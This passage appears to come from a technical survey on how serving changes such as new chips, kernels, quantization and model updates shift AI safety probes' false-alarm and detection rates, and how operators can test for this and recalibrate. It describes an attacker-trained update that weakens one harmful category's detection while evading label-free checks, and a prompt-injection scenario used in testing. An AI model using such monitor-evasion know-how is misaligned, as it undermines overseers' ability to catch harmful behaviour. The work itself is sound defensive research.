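The absence of user complaints is much weaker evidence about other monitors. Anthropic's probes for Claude Mythos Preview recorded cyber misuse without blocking anything, so users would not have noticed a false alarm. Where a probe passes suspicious cases to a second classifier, that classifier can clear most of the extra alarms. Suppose a probe flags 1% of harmless requests and the second stage clears 95% of them. If a new kernel doubled the probe's rate, the second stage would have 10,000 more cases to examine per million harmless requests, but at most 500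 more users would notice, and fewer if the new cases were easy to clear. A serving change that lowered the scores would cause missed attacks but no complaints.

Companies also have reason to keep quiet about such events, because details of when a monitor was weak could help attackers. They could still publish the share of stored benign prompts that a monitor flagged before and after a change of chip or kernel, which would not expose any user's conversation.

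## Tests that separate harmless shifts from real ones

When alarms rise after a serving change, an operator can't tell the cause from the alarm log alone. The new stack may give different scores to the same text, the model may word its harmless answers differently, or the model may be behaving worse. The operator can measure the first effect fairly easily by running the same text through both stacks. Telling harmless rewording from worse behaviour takes longer because someone has to judge the answers.

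### Scoring the same text on both stacks

Suppose an operator has logged 10,000 conversations, of which the monitor flagged 100. After a serving change, the operator has the new stack answer the same user messages, and the monitor flags 130 of the results. The operator also feeds the old conversations through the new stack as finished text, so that the model generates nothing new:

| Text | Stack that computes the scores | Alarms |
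|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 |
| Old | New | 102 |
| New | New | 130 |

Of the 30 additional alarms, two come from the new stack's effect on the scores, and the other 28 come with the changed text.

The operator can check this split by running the new text through the old stack. If the old stack flags about 128 of the new conversations, the two effects are additive. If it flags only 105, the new text raises extra alarms mainly on the new stack, and the operator can't attribute the 28 alarms to the text alone.

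A net change of two alarms can also be the result of many flips. The new stack might flag 12 old conversations that used to pass and pass 10 that it used to flag, or it might flag 40 and pass 38. So the operator should list the flips in each direction. If flips are equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their total. With 12 and 10 flips, that is 4.7, so a difference of two could easily be chance. If the change of text adds 70 alarms and removes 42, the standard deviation is 10.6, and a difference of 28 is unlikely to be chance.

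Above temperature zero, answers differ between runs even if the operator changes nothing. A second run on the old stack shows how much. If it produces 97 or 104 alarms, the new stack's 130 is unusually high, but if it produces 128, the serving change probably isn't the cause. In long conversations, a user's next message replies to the old answer, so the operator can regenerate one answer at a time and keep the recorded conversation before it.

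A reviewer then has to read the old and new answers in the conversations where the monitor's verdict changed with the text, preferably without knowing which stack produced each answer. If 3 of the new answers and 2 of the old ones are harmful, the monitor is mostly reacting to wording. If the numbers are 31 and 2, the model is behaving worse and most of the extra alarms are correct. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the other conversations, since the monitor may miss harmful answers from both stacks.

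*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to another quantity, the choice of the next token. The researchers generated answers with the 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, then fed them to a version quantized to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. The most likely next token was the same in both versions at 6,407 of 6,531 positions (98.1%). That is about one difference every 53 tokens, so if the quantized model had written its own answers, most long ones would have diverged from the originals. Comparing those answers directly would have mixed the effect of quantization with the effects of earlier differences in the text.

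Khatri suggests that a monitor of generated text could always run the finished answer through the model again under a fixed configuration and probe the resulting activations. The text would still vary with the serving stack, but staff could reproduce the score behind any alarm. This method would require an extra pass through the model for each answer.

### Checking a threshold with harmless prompts

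A company that limits staff access to conversations, as Anthropic does, may not be able to read many logged answers, but it can still run stored benign prompts through the new serving stack. If a probe uses only the prompt, any alarm it raises on these prompts is false, regardless of the model's answer.

Shire and Kim tested several checks of this kind on their model updates, where frozen thresholds had often failed. Their "estimated-rate check" needs only the old threshold *T* and the scores of the stored prompts. It puts the mean and standard deviation of the new scores (μ₁ and σ₁) and of the old ones (μ₀ and σ₀) into the bell-curve formula for the false-positive rate, and takes the ratio:

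*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a flag if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, with a threshold of 2.326, if the mean score rises from 0 to 0.2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.05, *G* is about 2.1 and the check raises a flag. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the error affects both rates, so part of it cancels out.

Shire and Kim used 156 test cases, each combining a dataset, a layer and an update from their first group. They called a case damaged if the real false-positive rate, measured on prompts the check had not used, had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less. About 103 cases were damaged, averaged over the reshuffles of the prompts.

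| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Recount of alarms on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule, which applies Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe, missed nearly all the damage. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy without labels, missed half the damage at its standard cut-off. However, it ranked the cases slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952), so a different cut-off might make it competitive.

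The recount is the most direct check. It counts how many stored prompts the old threshold flags now. It is sometimes wrong because the counts are small. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the old count is about 10. If the true rate rises by half, the expected count is 15, but about one time in eight it will be 20 or more, which looks like a doubling. With 10,000 prompts, the same increase would give an expected count of 150, and chance would almost never raise it to 200.

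The estimated rate uses every score, not just the few above the threshold, so it needs fewer prompts than the recount. Shire and Kim correctly predicted that it would rank cases better than the recount when only 200 prompts were available. An operator with many thousands of stored prompts has less reason to rely on the bell curve and can recount instead.

The bell curve did cause errors when Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who moved every score by the same amount. The estimated-rate check flagged 95.1% of the damaged cases but cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged ones, and at least four fifths of its false flags came when the attacker had lowered the scores. The thick upper tail of real scores could explain these errors, but one of the four predictions Shire and Kim had derived from this explanation failed.

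The check's performance also varied between updates. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, it caught only about one of three damaged layers. On nine models that Shire and Kim had fine-tuned themselves, it flagged 95.9% of the damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of the rest. None of these cases was a quantization or kernel change, but the false-positive rate barely moved in their comparison of two NVIDIA chips, which suggests that a recount wouldn't raise a flag after a similar change of chip.

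### Why a test for any shift raises too many alarms

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most damage, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged cases. It measures the largest gap, at any value, between the share of old scores and the share of new scores below that value. For bell-shaped scores, that gap is near the middle of the distribution, far from a strict threshold.

With 1,000 prompts on each side and the usual 5% significance level, the test flags a gap of about 6 percentage points. A shift of 0.16 standard deviations produces a gap that large, although it raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. With 10,000 prompts on each side, the test would detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which raises the rate to about 1.1%. So the test flags increasingly trivial shifts as the operator collects more data. If the scores of 1% of harmless prompts jump above the alarm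 threshold, false alarms double, but the test can miss this, as AUROC can, because the gap is only one percentage point.

False flags would be an even bigger problem in practice, because the threshold was damaged in two thirds of Shire and Kim's cases, and most serving changes probably don't damage it. Suppose 5 of 100 serving changes damage the threshold and the checks perform as they did in the study. Both checks would flag nearly all 5, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would also flag about 43 harmless changes, compared with about 10 for the estimated-rate check. Staff who had investigated dozens of false flags might well start ignoring flags altogether.

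Measuring the overall similarity of activations works no better. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, CKA never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet the frozen probe raised about three times as many false alarms. Khatri changed only the batch size in bf16 and measured a typical CKA of 0.64 at the twentieth generated token, but the verdicts flipped about equally in both directions. An operator relying on CKA would have worried about the batch size change instead of the model update.

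Some tests are designed to detect any shift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one for customers who want to know whether a provider has changed a model. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. After about ten requests at each of two different times, the customer averages each token's log probability for each time and measures how far the averages have moved. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the customer pools the two sets of requests, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large.

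The test used by Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found, for instance, 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. They don't try to separate new weights from new kernels or chips, because either can make a customer's results hard to reproduce. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests only whether the model's parameters are still the same, but it would also count a harmless quantization as a change.

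A cheap test like this can be useful for deciding when to recheck a monitor. Someone who runs a text monitor on a hosted model gets no notice when the provider installs a new kernel. They could recheck the monitor when the test flags a change, but the flag alone wouldn't show whether the monitor still works.

### Learning how much variation is normal

One test measures how much results vary across configurations that the operator already accepts, and flags only results outside that range. *DiFR* does this for tokens and activations. Its audit of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B used temperature zero, but the method also works for randomly sampled text if the tester knows the random seed.

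Most serving software samples a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. If ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number and τ the temperature, the total is

*z* = ℓ + τ*g*

Someone who knows the seed can regenerate every *g*. The token test then has four steps:

1. Feed the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass.
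2. Add the same random numbers and find the token with the highest total.
3. Subtract the total of the token that the other stack actually chose. The result, called the margin, is zero if the tokens match. Cap very large margins so that a few can't dominate.
4. Average the margins over many tokens and compare the average with the range found on trusted configurations.

Suppose two tokens score 12.0 and 11.9, and the random numbers raise them to 12.3 and 12.4. The second token is then the correct choice, and if the other stack chose the first, the margin is 0.1.

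To find the normal range, the researchers ran each model on two types of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H200, using one chip or four. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the evidence comes from the small remainder, and the test needs a lot of text. This table gives AUROC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
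| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens' results | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change when both sides used the same chips and software. Accepting more kinds of chip as normal widens the normal range, which hides small changes.

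Averages can also hide rare faults. The researchers simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin didn't reveal the bug, but a version that counted only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An operator worried about a fault like Anthropic's dropped tokens would want to run both versions.

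The activation test needs much less text because activations differ slightly even when the tokens match. Both sides multiply each activation **a** by the same random table of numbers *P*, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful:

**f** = *P***a**

They then measure the distance between the two short lists. Random tables of this kind roughly preserve distances, so this step loses little information. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. The short lists can take less than half a byte per token on average, so an operator could store them routinely and compare them after a change.

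This test is too sensitive for predicting false alarms, though. It can detect 4-bit weights after two tokens, but Duan's frozen probes kept nearly all their AUROC on 4-bit models. An operator who has the probe can measure the change in its scores directly.

The activation test also separated runs with the wrong random seed from trusted runs, with an AUROC of about 0.85, even though the seed has no effect on activations once the text is fixed. *DiFR* attributes results of this kind to hardware, because the trusted runs came from several chip setups and each suspect run from only one. The false difference disappeared at thresholds that allowed at most 1% false alarms, where detection was close to chance.

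### Deciding what counts as normal

These tests depend on which configurations the operator accepts. *DiFR* originally counted a run with Hugging Face's software as trusted because it used the right weights and number format. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, that run's average margin was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. The paper left the run out of the main comparison for that model because including it would have made real misconfigurations look normal. The same software caused no such problem on the other two models.

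They also suggest a simpler way to set the range. The operator picks one barely acceptable change, such as an 8-bit cache, and flags anything that moves the results further. This makes the decision explicit, but the operator still needs other evidence that the chosen change is harmless.

Prompt templates cause a similar problem. In the audit of Llama providers, Groq and SiliconFlow scored about as expected for the number formats they advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra had high scores, but both used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

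*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, includes such choices in the normal range from the start. It is a test for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The tester doesn't need the random seed, only the text and a local copy of the advertised model. For each answer, the tester computes

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

where *s* is how surprising each token is to the local copy, *H* is how surprising a token would be on average at that position, and σ² is the variance. The tester then chooses the one temperature that brings the *z* values of the whole batch closest to zero overall. This removes most shifts that affect all answers alike, such as those from a new temperature or system prompt. Answers that still have a *z* above 3 look as if another model wrote them, and the tester counts them.

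The tester sets the threshold for that count using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, system prompt, number format and repetition penalty. For each configuration, the tester finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When two older tests had to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, they detected no replacements in the settings where the researchers compared the tests.

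The results depended heavily on the choice of configurations. Without repetition penalties in the list, the test would have flagged the model developer's own service, which applies one. But tolerating harmless configurations also makes real substitutions harder to detect. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never detected a 10% replacement and detected a 25% replacement only 7% of the time.

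*API-TAIL* treats a shift shared by all answers as legitimate, which makes sense for catching substitution. But a new serving stack that causes such a shift could pass this test and still break a frozen probe.

Two other approaches deal with numerical noise more directly. *TAO* (2025) measures the normal error of each operation across inputs and chips, adds a safety margin, and uses the result to narrow a disagreement down to one operation, which could help engineers find a faulty kernel. Cankaya needs no normal range. He records the hardware, software and batch size, then predicts the output exactly, even on a different generation of NVIDIA chip. Any mismatch means the stack did not run as recorded. After a deliberate change, however, a perfect match shows only that the new stack is running as intended, so the operator still has to check the monitor.

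### Why harmful prompts are needed too

The checks on stored benign prompts don't measure whether a monitor still catches attacks. After the Mistral-7B-Instruct update that halved the probe's detection rate, recounting false alarms on benign prompts would have shown that they had fallen, but the operator would have needed labelled harmful prompts to measure how much detection had dropped.

Shire and Kim also built an attack that their label-free check could miss. They assumed the attacker controls the model update and trains it to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts while changing as little else as possible. They tried three categories, with five training runs each at the stronger of two settings. For one category, three of the five runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule.

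The estimated-rate check missed these runs because it uses only harmless prompts, whose scores had hardly moved. AUROC missed them because it averages over all harmful prompts. If a category makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, AUROC can fall by at most 0.05 even if every prompt in that category drops to the bottom of the ranking. A serving change might accidentally have a similar effect if it damaged a weak feature that only one category depends on, though nobody seems to have reported a case.

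Shire and Kim then tried a "canary" check, which uses labelled harmful prompts that the operator keeps secret. They used 47 to 99 prompts for each category and raised a flag if detection in any category fell by more than a set limit. The check flagged all eight of the strong attacks that had cut detection by at least 10 points, including the three that the other checks had missed. It raised no false flags in 603 tests on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen the limit to ensure this. They also designed the check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it.

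The canary prompts were better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in only five of nine cases. That isn't surprising with sets this small, since one prompt in a set of 50 changes the score by two percentage points. The check also covers only the categories that the operator thought to include.

Even a monitor that catches every canary prompt does not measure how the model answers. A model's behaviour can get much worse even when the shift in its activations is numerically ordinary, as happened when Kadadekar's quantized models stopped refusing.

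To find out whether a shift is harmless, the operator has to send harmful prompts to both the old and new serving stacks, at the temperature users get, and judge the answers. Large increases in harmful answers are easy to detect, but small ones need many prompts. If the old stack complies with 2% of harmful requests and the new one with 4%, the operator needs about 1,100 prompts on each stack for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the new stack gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

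The prompts also have to match the monitor's purpose. Refusal tests show little about whether a model deceives people, so an operator with a deception probe needs situations in which the model has a reason to lie and the truth is known, such as the games and pressured roles in the FIBS dataset. The operator could then run these on both stacks and compare how often the model lies with how often the probe raises an alarm, which would show whether extra alarms reflect extra lies.

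## Trials of recalibration and repair

Operators have to deal with the extra false alarms or missed attacks a serving change causes, even when it hasn't made the model less safe. The simplest repair is to set a new threshold. Repairs that take more work include correcting the activations before they reach the probe, using a more robust kind of probe, and preventing the numerical changes. Researchers have mostly tested these repairs on new or fine-tuned versions of a model, where probes fail more often than they do after a change of chip or kernel, so most operators would face easier cases than the ones tested.

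### Choosing a new threshold

To reset a threshold, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the new configuration, sorts the scores, and picks the score that gives the target false-alarm rate. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, that is the tenth-highest score. This requires no new labels or changes to the probe. The operator needs the stored prompts because their old scores don't show how the new configuration responds to them.

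Shire and Kim tried re-setting the threshold on the nine comparisons in their first group of model updates, where the frozen threshold had flagged up to 17 times as many harmless prompts as before. After the re-set, the average false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. When they used 1,000 fresh harmless prompts from the same datasets, it was between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The re-set also worked for a small neural network in place of the linear probe, though they checked only that the rate was within a factor of two of its target.

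Probability predicts averages this close to the target. Shire and Kim drew the stored and test prompts at random from one pool, so a test prompt is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking with the 1,000 stored prompts. Its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The trial shows that the method works when the stored prompts resemble the traffic, which an operator has to ensure. *The Base Case*, the anonymous paper that Shire and Kim describe, found that a re-set on harmless inputs from a different population left the rate off target.

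Re-setting the threshold also doesn't always restore the old detection rate, because a new threshold can't make up for a weaker probe signal. After Mistral-7B's update to a chat model, the re-set brought false alarms on Aegis 2.0 back from 15% to 1%, but cut detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the old model's 39.6%. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the re-set. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

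False alarms had not become rarer in any of the nine comparisons. If they did, the same procedure would lower the threshold, but these results don't show how well that works. The operator must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can move the threshold.

### How many harmless prompts a threshold needs

Shire and Kim averaged their results over 1,000 random splits, but an operator sets the threshold only once and may get an unlucky sample. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of attempts. With 10,000 prompts and the hundredth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The relative error is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of stored prompts at or above the threshold, so it is about 32% for 10 prompts and 10% for 100. A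 threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate needs ten times as many stored prompts as one set for 1% to achieve the same relative precision.

Some operators may want a guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays below a limit. Conformal methods provide one kind of guarantee, using the same ranking argument as above. If the operator has *m* harmless scores and flags anything above the highest, a new harmless case raises an alarm with a probability of at most 1/(*m* + 1), so 99 prompts are enough for a 1% limit and 999 for 0.1%. But this limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. With 99 prompts, about one threshold in twenty would flag more than 3% of harmless cases.

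Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stronger guarantee, which applies with 95% confidence to the threshold the operator actually has. A threshold at the highest of *m* harmless scores can flag more than 1% of harmless cases only if none of the *m* prompts scored in the top 1%. The chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself *m* times. For a limit α and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the operator therefore needs

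*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this gives 59 harmless prompts for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

Those are minimums, and a threshold at the highest harmless score misses more attacks than a lower one would. With more prompts, the operator can set the threshold at a lower score and keep the same guarantee. This table shows the options for a 1% limit. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve example, in which a threshold that flags exactly 1% of harmless requests catches 75% of harmful ones.

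| Stored harmless prompts | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% | 73% |

The guarantee lowers detection by 14 percentage points with 299 prompts, but by only about 2 points with 10,000. For a 0.1% limit, the corresponding numbers of prompts are 2,995, 10,000 and 100,000.

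The monitor must also flag only scores strictly above the chosen score. This matters when several prompts have the same score, which can happen when a coarse number format rounds the scores.

### When the guarantee holds

Gao's guarantee assumes that the stored prompts and the future harmless cases are independent draws from the same population, and that the probe stays fixed after the operator sets the threshold. After a serving change, the old scores no longer represent the new ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. Shire and Kim point out that the operator could regain a guarantee by using the new configuration to score harmless prompts from the deployment's traffic.

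Gao ties each threshold to a written record of how the operator obtained it. The record includes what the monitor should detect, when it reads the model, what counts as one case, and which harmless cases set the threshold. Before setting the threshold, the operator also fixes the layer, the way of combining tokens, the prompt template and the exact model, identified by a digital fingerprint. Anyone who later changes one of these has to show that the threshold still works or set a new one. Gao did not test a serving change, but by the same logic the record should also include the number format, the kernels and the chip. Khatri likewise recommends stating the serving configuration alongside any test of a probe.

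Gao's own tests show how the guarantee can fail. In one, an AI agent read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold, with 95% confidence that the probe would flag at most 10% of such cases. On new tasks, it flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same population as the old ones, the chance of 14 or more flags would have been about 0.2%. The model and the probe hadn't changed, so the difference in tasks probably caused the extra false alarms.

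In another test, with an agent that used business software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases. A 10% limit needs 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero.

The definition of a case also affects how many prompts the operator needs. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each of an agent's 20 replies, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An operator who wants to interrupt at most 1% of harmless conversations should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each conversation, so 10,000 replies from 500 conversations count as 500 cases.

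A guarantee about false alarms also does not ensure detection. In the hidden-instruction test, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction at least once.

### Carrying over a rank from live traffic

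An operator who has no prompts known to be harmless can recalibrate on ordinary traffic using quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold to flag the same share of requests as the old one did. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 unlabelled requests, 1% of them harmful. The false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target as long as the share of harmful requests stayed the same.

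The method failed when harmful requests became more common. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the old threshold might flag 14 requests, 4 of them harmful and 10 harmless. If attacks then raise the number of harmful requests to 50, the new threshold still flags the 14 highest-scoring requests, but these might now be 11 harmful and 3 harmless ones. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.3%, but the probe catches only 22% of attacks instead of 40%.

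Shire and Kim measured losses of about this size. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate on the Aegis data fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of the harmful prompts. When the share was 25%, the probe caught at most 5% of them. So this method would make the monitor weakest during a surge of attacks.

After a serving change, the operator may be able to avoid the problem by running the same logged requests through both configurations, because both then receive the same share of harmful requests. This requires the old serving stack, or at least its scores, and permission to keep users' requests.

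### Re-standardising the activations

Many probes standardise each number in an activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the probe's training prompts. If a serving change shifts or stretches the activations, the operator can remeasure the means and standard deviations on the new configuration and keep the probe's weights and threshold.

This worked fairly well when Shire and Kim used the original training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target in the nine comparisons. Correcting the means alone produced about three quarters of the improvement on the Aegis data.

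When the repairs used live traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate rose to between 4.7 and 9.8 times its target on Aegis and to 22 and 24 times on WildGuardMix. Harmless prompts alone gave similar results. Each of these repairs was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine comparisons.

For example, suppose one number in the activation averages 4 on harmless prompts and 6 on harmful ones. On the balanced training set, the mean is 5, so a typical harmless prompt is 1 below the mean. In traffic with 1% harmful requests, the mean is 4.02, so the same prompt is only 0.02 below it. The probe's input for that prompt therefore shifts almost a full unit toward the harmful side, even if the model hasn't changed. Because most of the prompts in traffic belong to one class, the new standard deviation is also smaller, and dividing by it spreads the scores further.

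The operator therefore needs the old training prompts, or another set with the same mix of harmful and harmless ones. Re-setting the threshold requires only harmless prompts, and it came closer to the target.

Correcting for a shift in mean activations may be more useful when a probe has lost detection. Shire and Kim describe an unpublished study of compressed models in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts after pruning. Re-centring the probe's inputs on the compressed model's average activations recovered most of the lost detection without changing the threshold, at least at the study's main layers. Of the available trials, this one is the closest to repairing a monitor after a serving change.

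### Mapping new activations back to old ones

Realignment is a more thorough correction. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and uses the resulting pairs of activations to fit a matrix *A* that maps each new activation **h** to an estimate of the old one. The frozen probe then takes *A***h** as input instead of **h**.

Duan reports that in 105 of 216 tests, the probe hadn't become bad enough to need repair. Realignment fixed the probe in the other 111, so Duan never had to adjust the scores or retrain the probe. The probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the activations no longer came from the same prompt, the map made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the matching between the two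 models.

Duan used a fairly lenient standard for success, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would have passed at 0.90, though many probes did much better. The repaired cases appear to come from fine-tuned models, so the trial doesn't directly cover changes in the serving stack.

Shire and Kim got less encouraging results for the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They fitted two kinds of map on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. Ridge regression allows *A* to stretch and mix the activations but penalises large numbers in the table, while a Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect the activations. They applied both to their two groups of model updates and to nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases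 after ridge regression and in 13 of 27 after the Procrustes map.

Realignment damaged some thresholds that had been working. In the second group of nine updates, six frozen thresholds kept their false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of its old value without any repair. After ridge regression, none of the nine was that close to the target, and after the Procrustes map, five were.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Duan's probes had become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, and realignment restored the ranking. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so there was almost no AUROC to recover, but they needed a correct threshold. A map can restore the ranking while shifting or shrinking all the scores.

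Shrinkage may explain some of the trouble with ridge regression, whose estimates usually vary less than the values they estimate. In the earlier bell-curve example, a map that reduced every score by a tenth would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.5%. By Duan's test, this would be a complete success, because AUROC would stay the same.

An operator who still has labelled prompts can use them to choose the repair. If AUROC has barely changed, a new threshold is enough. If it has fallen, realignment is worth trying before training a new probe, which takes more work. After realignment, the operator should set a new threshold on the realigned scores.

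### Anchored probes

A different approach is to build a probe that depends less on the exact activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. The angle between an activation **u** and an anchor's activation **v** is

*s*(**u**, **v**) = arccos( **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖) )

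With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, and an ordinary linear probe reads that list. The angles don't depend on the activation's length, so a serving change that shrank all activations by 7% would not affect them, but a change in direction would.

In the main version of the method, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from many layers into one long list before they measure the angles. They trained such probes to recognise unsafe prompts in XSTest, then quantized or fine-tuned the model and left the probe and the anchors' activations unchanged. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points out of 100:

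| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B in NF4 | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | −3.6 | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.8 to −8.1 |
| Anchored, one layer | −2.6 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −6.5 to −13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers | −0.3 | −3.3 to −4.2 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The anchored probe on six layers was clearly the most stable. But on the fine-tuned 7B model, the anchored probe on a single layer did worse than an ordinary probe, so angles alone don't explain the gain. Much of it may come from combining layers, which makes damage to any one layer matter less. Bakker and Louizos did not include an ordinary probe on all six layers in this comparison, so we can't tell how much the anchors add.

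Running the anchors through the updated model as well, so that both sides of each angle move together, didn't work reliably. It cut the single-layer probe's worst loss on the 7B model from 13.0 points to 6.7, but on the 3B model it increased the six-layer probe's loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points in one setting and from 3.6 to 6.5 in another.

An anchored probe can also move to an entirely different model, because the list of angles has the same length for any model. The move requires one pass over the anchors and no new labels. When Bakker and Louizos used other labelled models to choose the best probe to transfer, the average transferred probe kept at least 85% of the same-model probe's margin over chance in AUROC in each type of task. For instance, an original AUROC of 0.90 would correspond to at least 0.84 after transfer. Ordinary probes performed at about chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B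 and Mistral-7B, two models with activations of the same size.

Some probes failed when transferred to another model. On GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model. Transferred probes for unsafe answers to one set of prompts averaged 0.58 on the same model, but this estimate is uncertain because very few of the answers were unsafe. In both cases, an operator without labelled examples from the new model would have had no warning of the failure.

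The results also don't show how false alarms would change at a frozen threshold, because Bakker and Louizos report AUROC and the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate, and neither measures this. Detection at the 10% rate often fell more than AUROC suggests. In one safety test, moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and detection from 99.5% to 76.0%. An operator who adopts an anchored probe should therefore still expect to set the threshold again after a change.

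### Preventing the numerical change

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size but slow the model down. According to LMSYS, the first version from Thinking Machines Lab slowed a model by 61.5%, and LMSYS's own version in September 2025 cut the average slowdown to 34%. Gond and colleagues tested the same software in January 2026 and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Newer kernels, such as DeepSeek's, may cause a much smaller slowdown.

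The slowdown can be larger when only a few requests need identical results. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which had to be reproducible. The standard software put the whole batch through the slower kernels, and speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this slowdown. It generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and then checks them in blocks of, for example, 64. Each check runs a fixed number of tokens through the model at once, so the kernels add the numbers in the same order every time. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the check's token. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be reproducible, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens.

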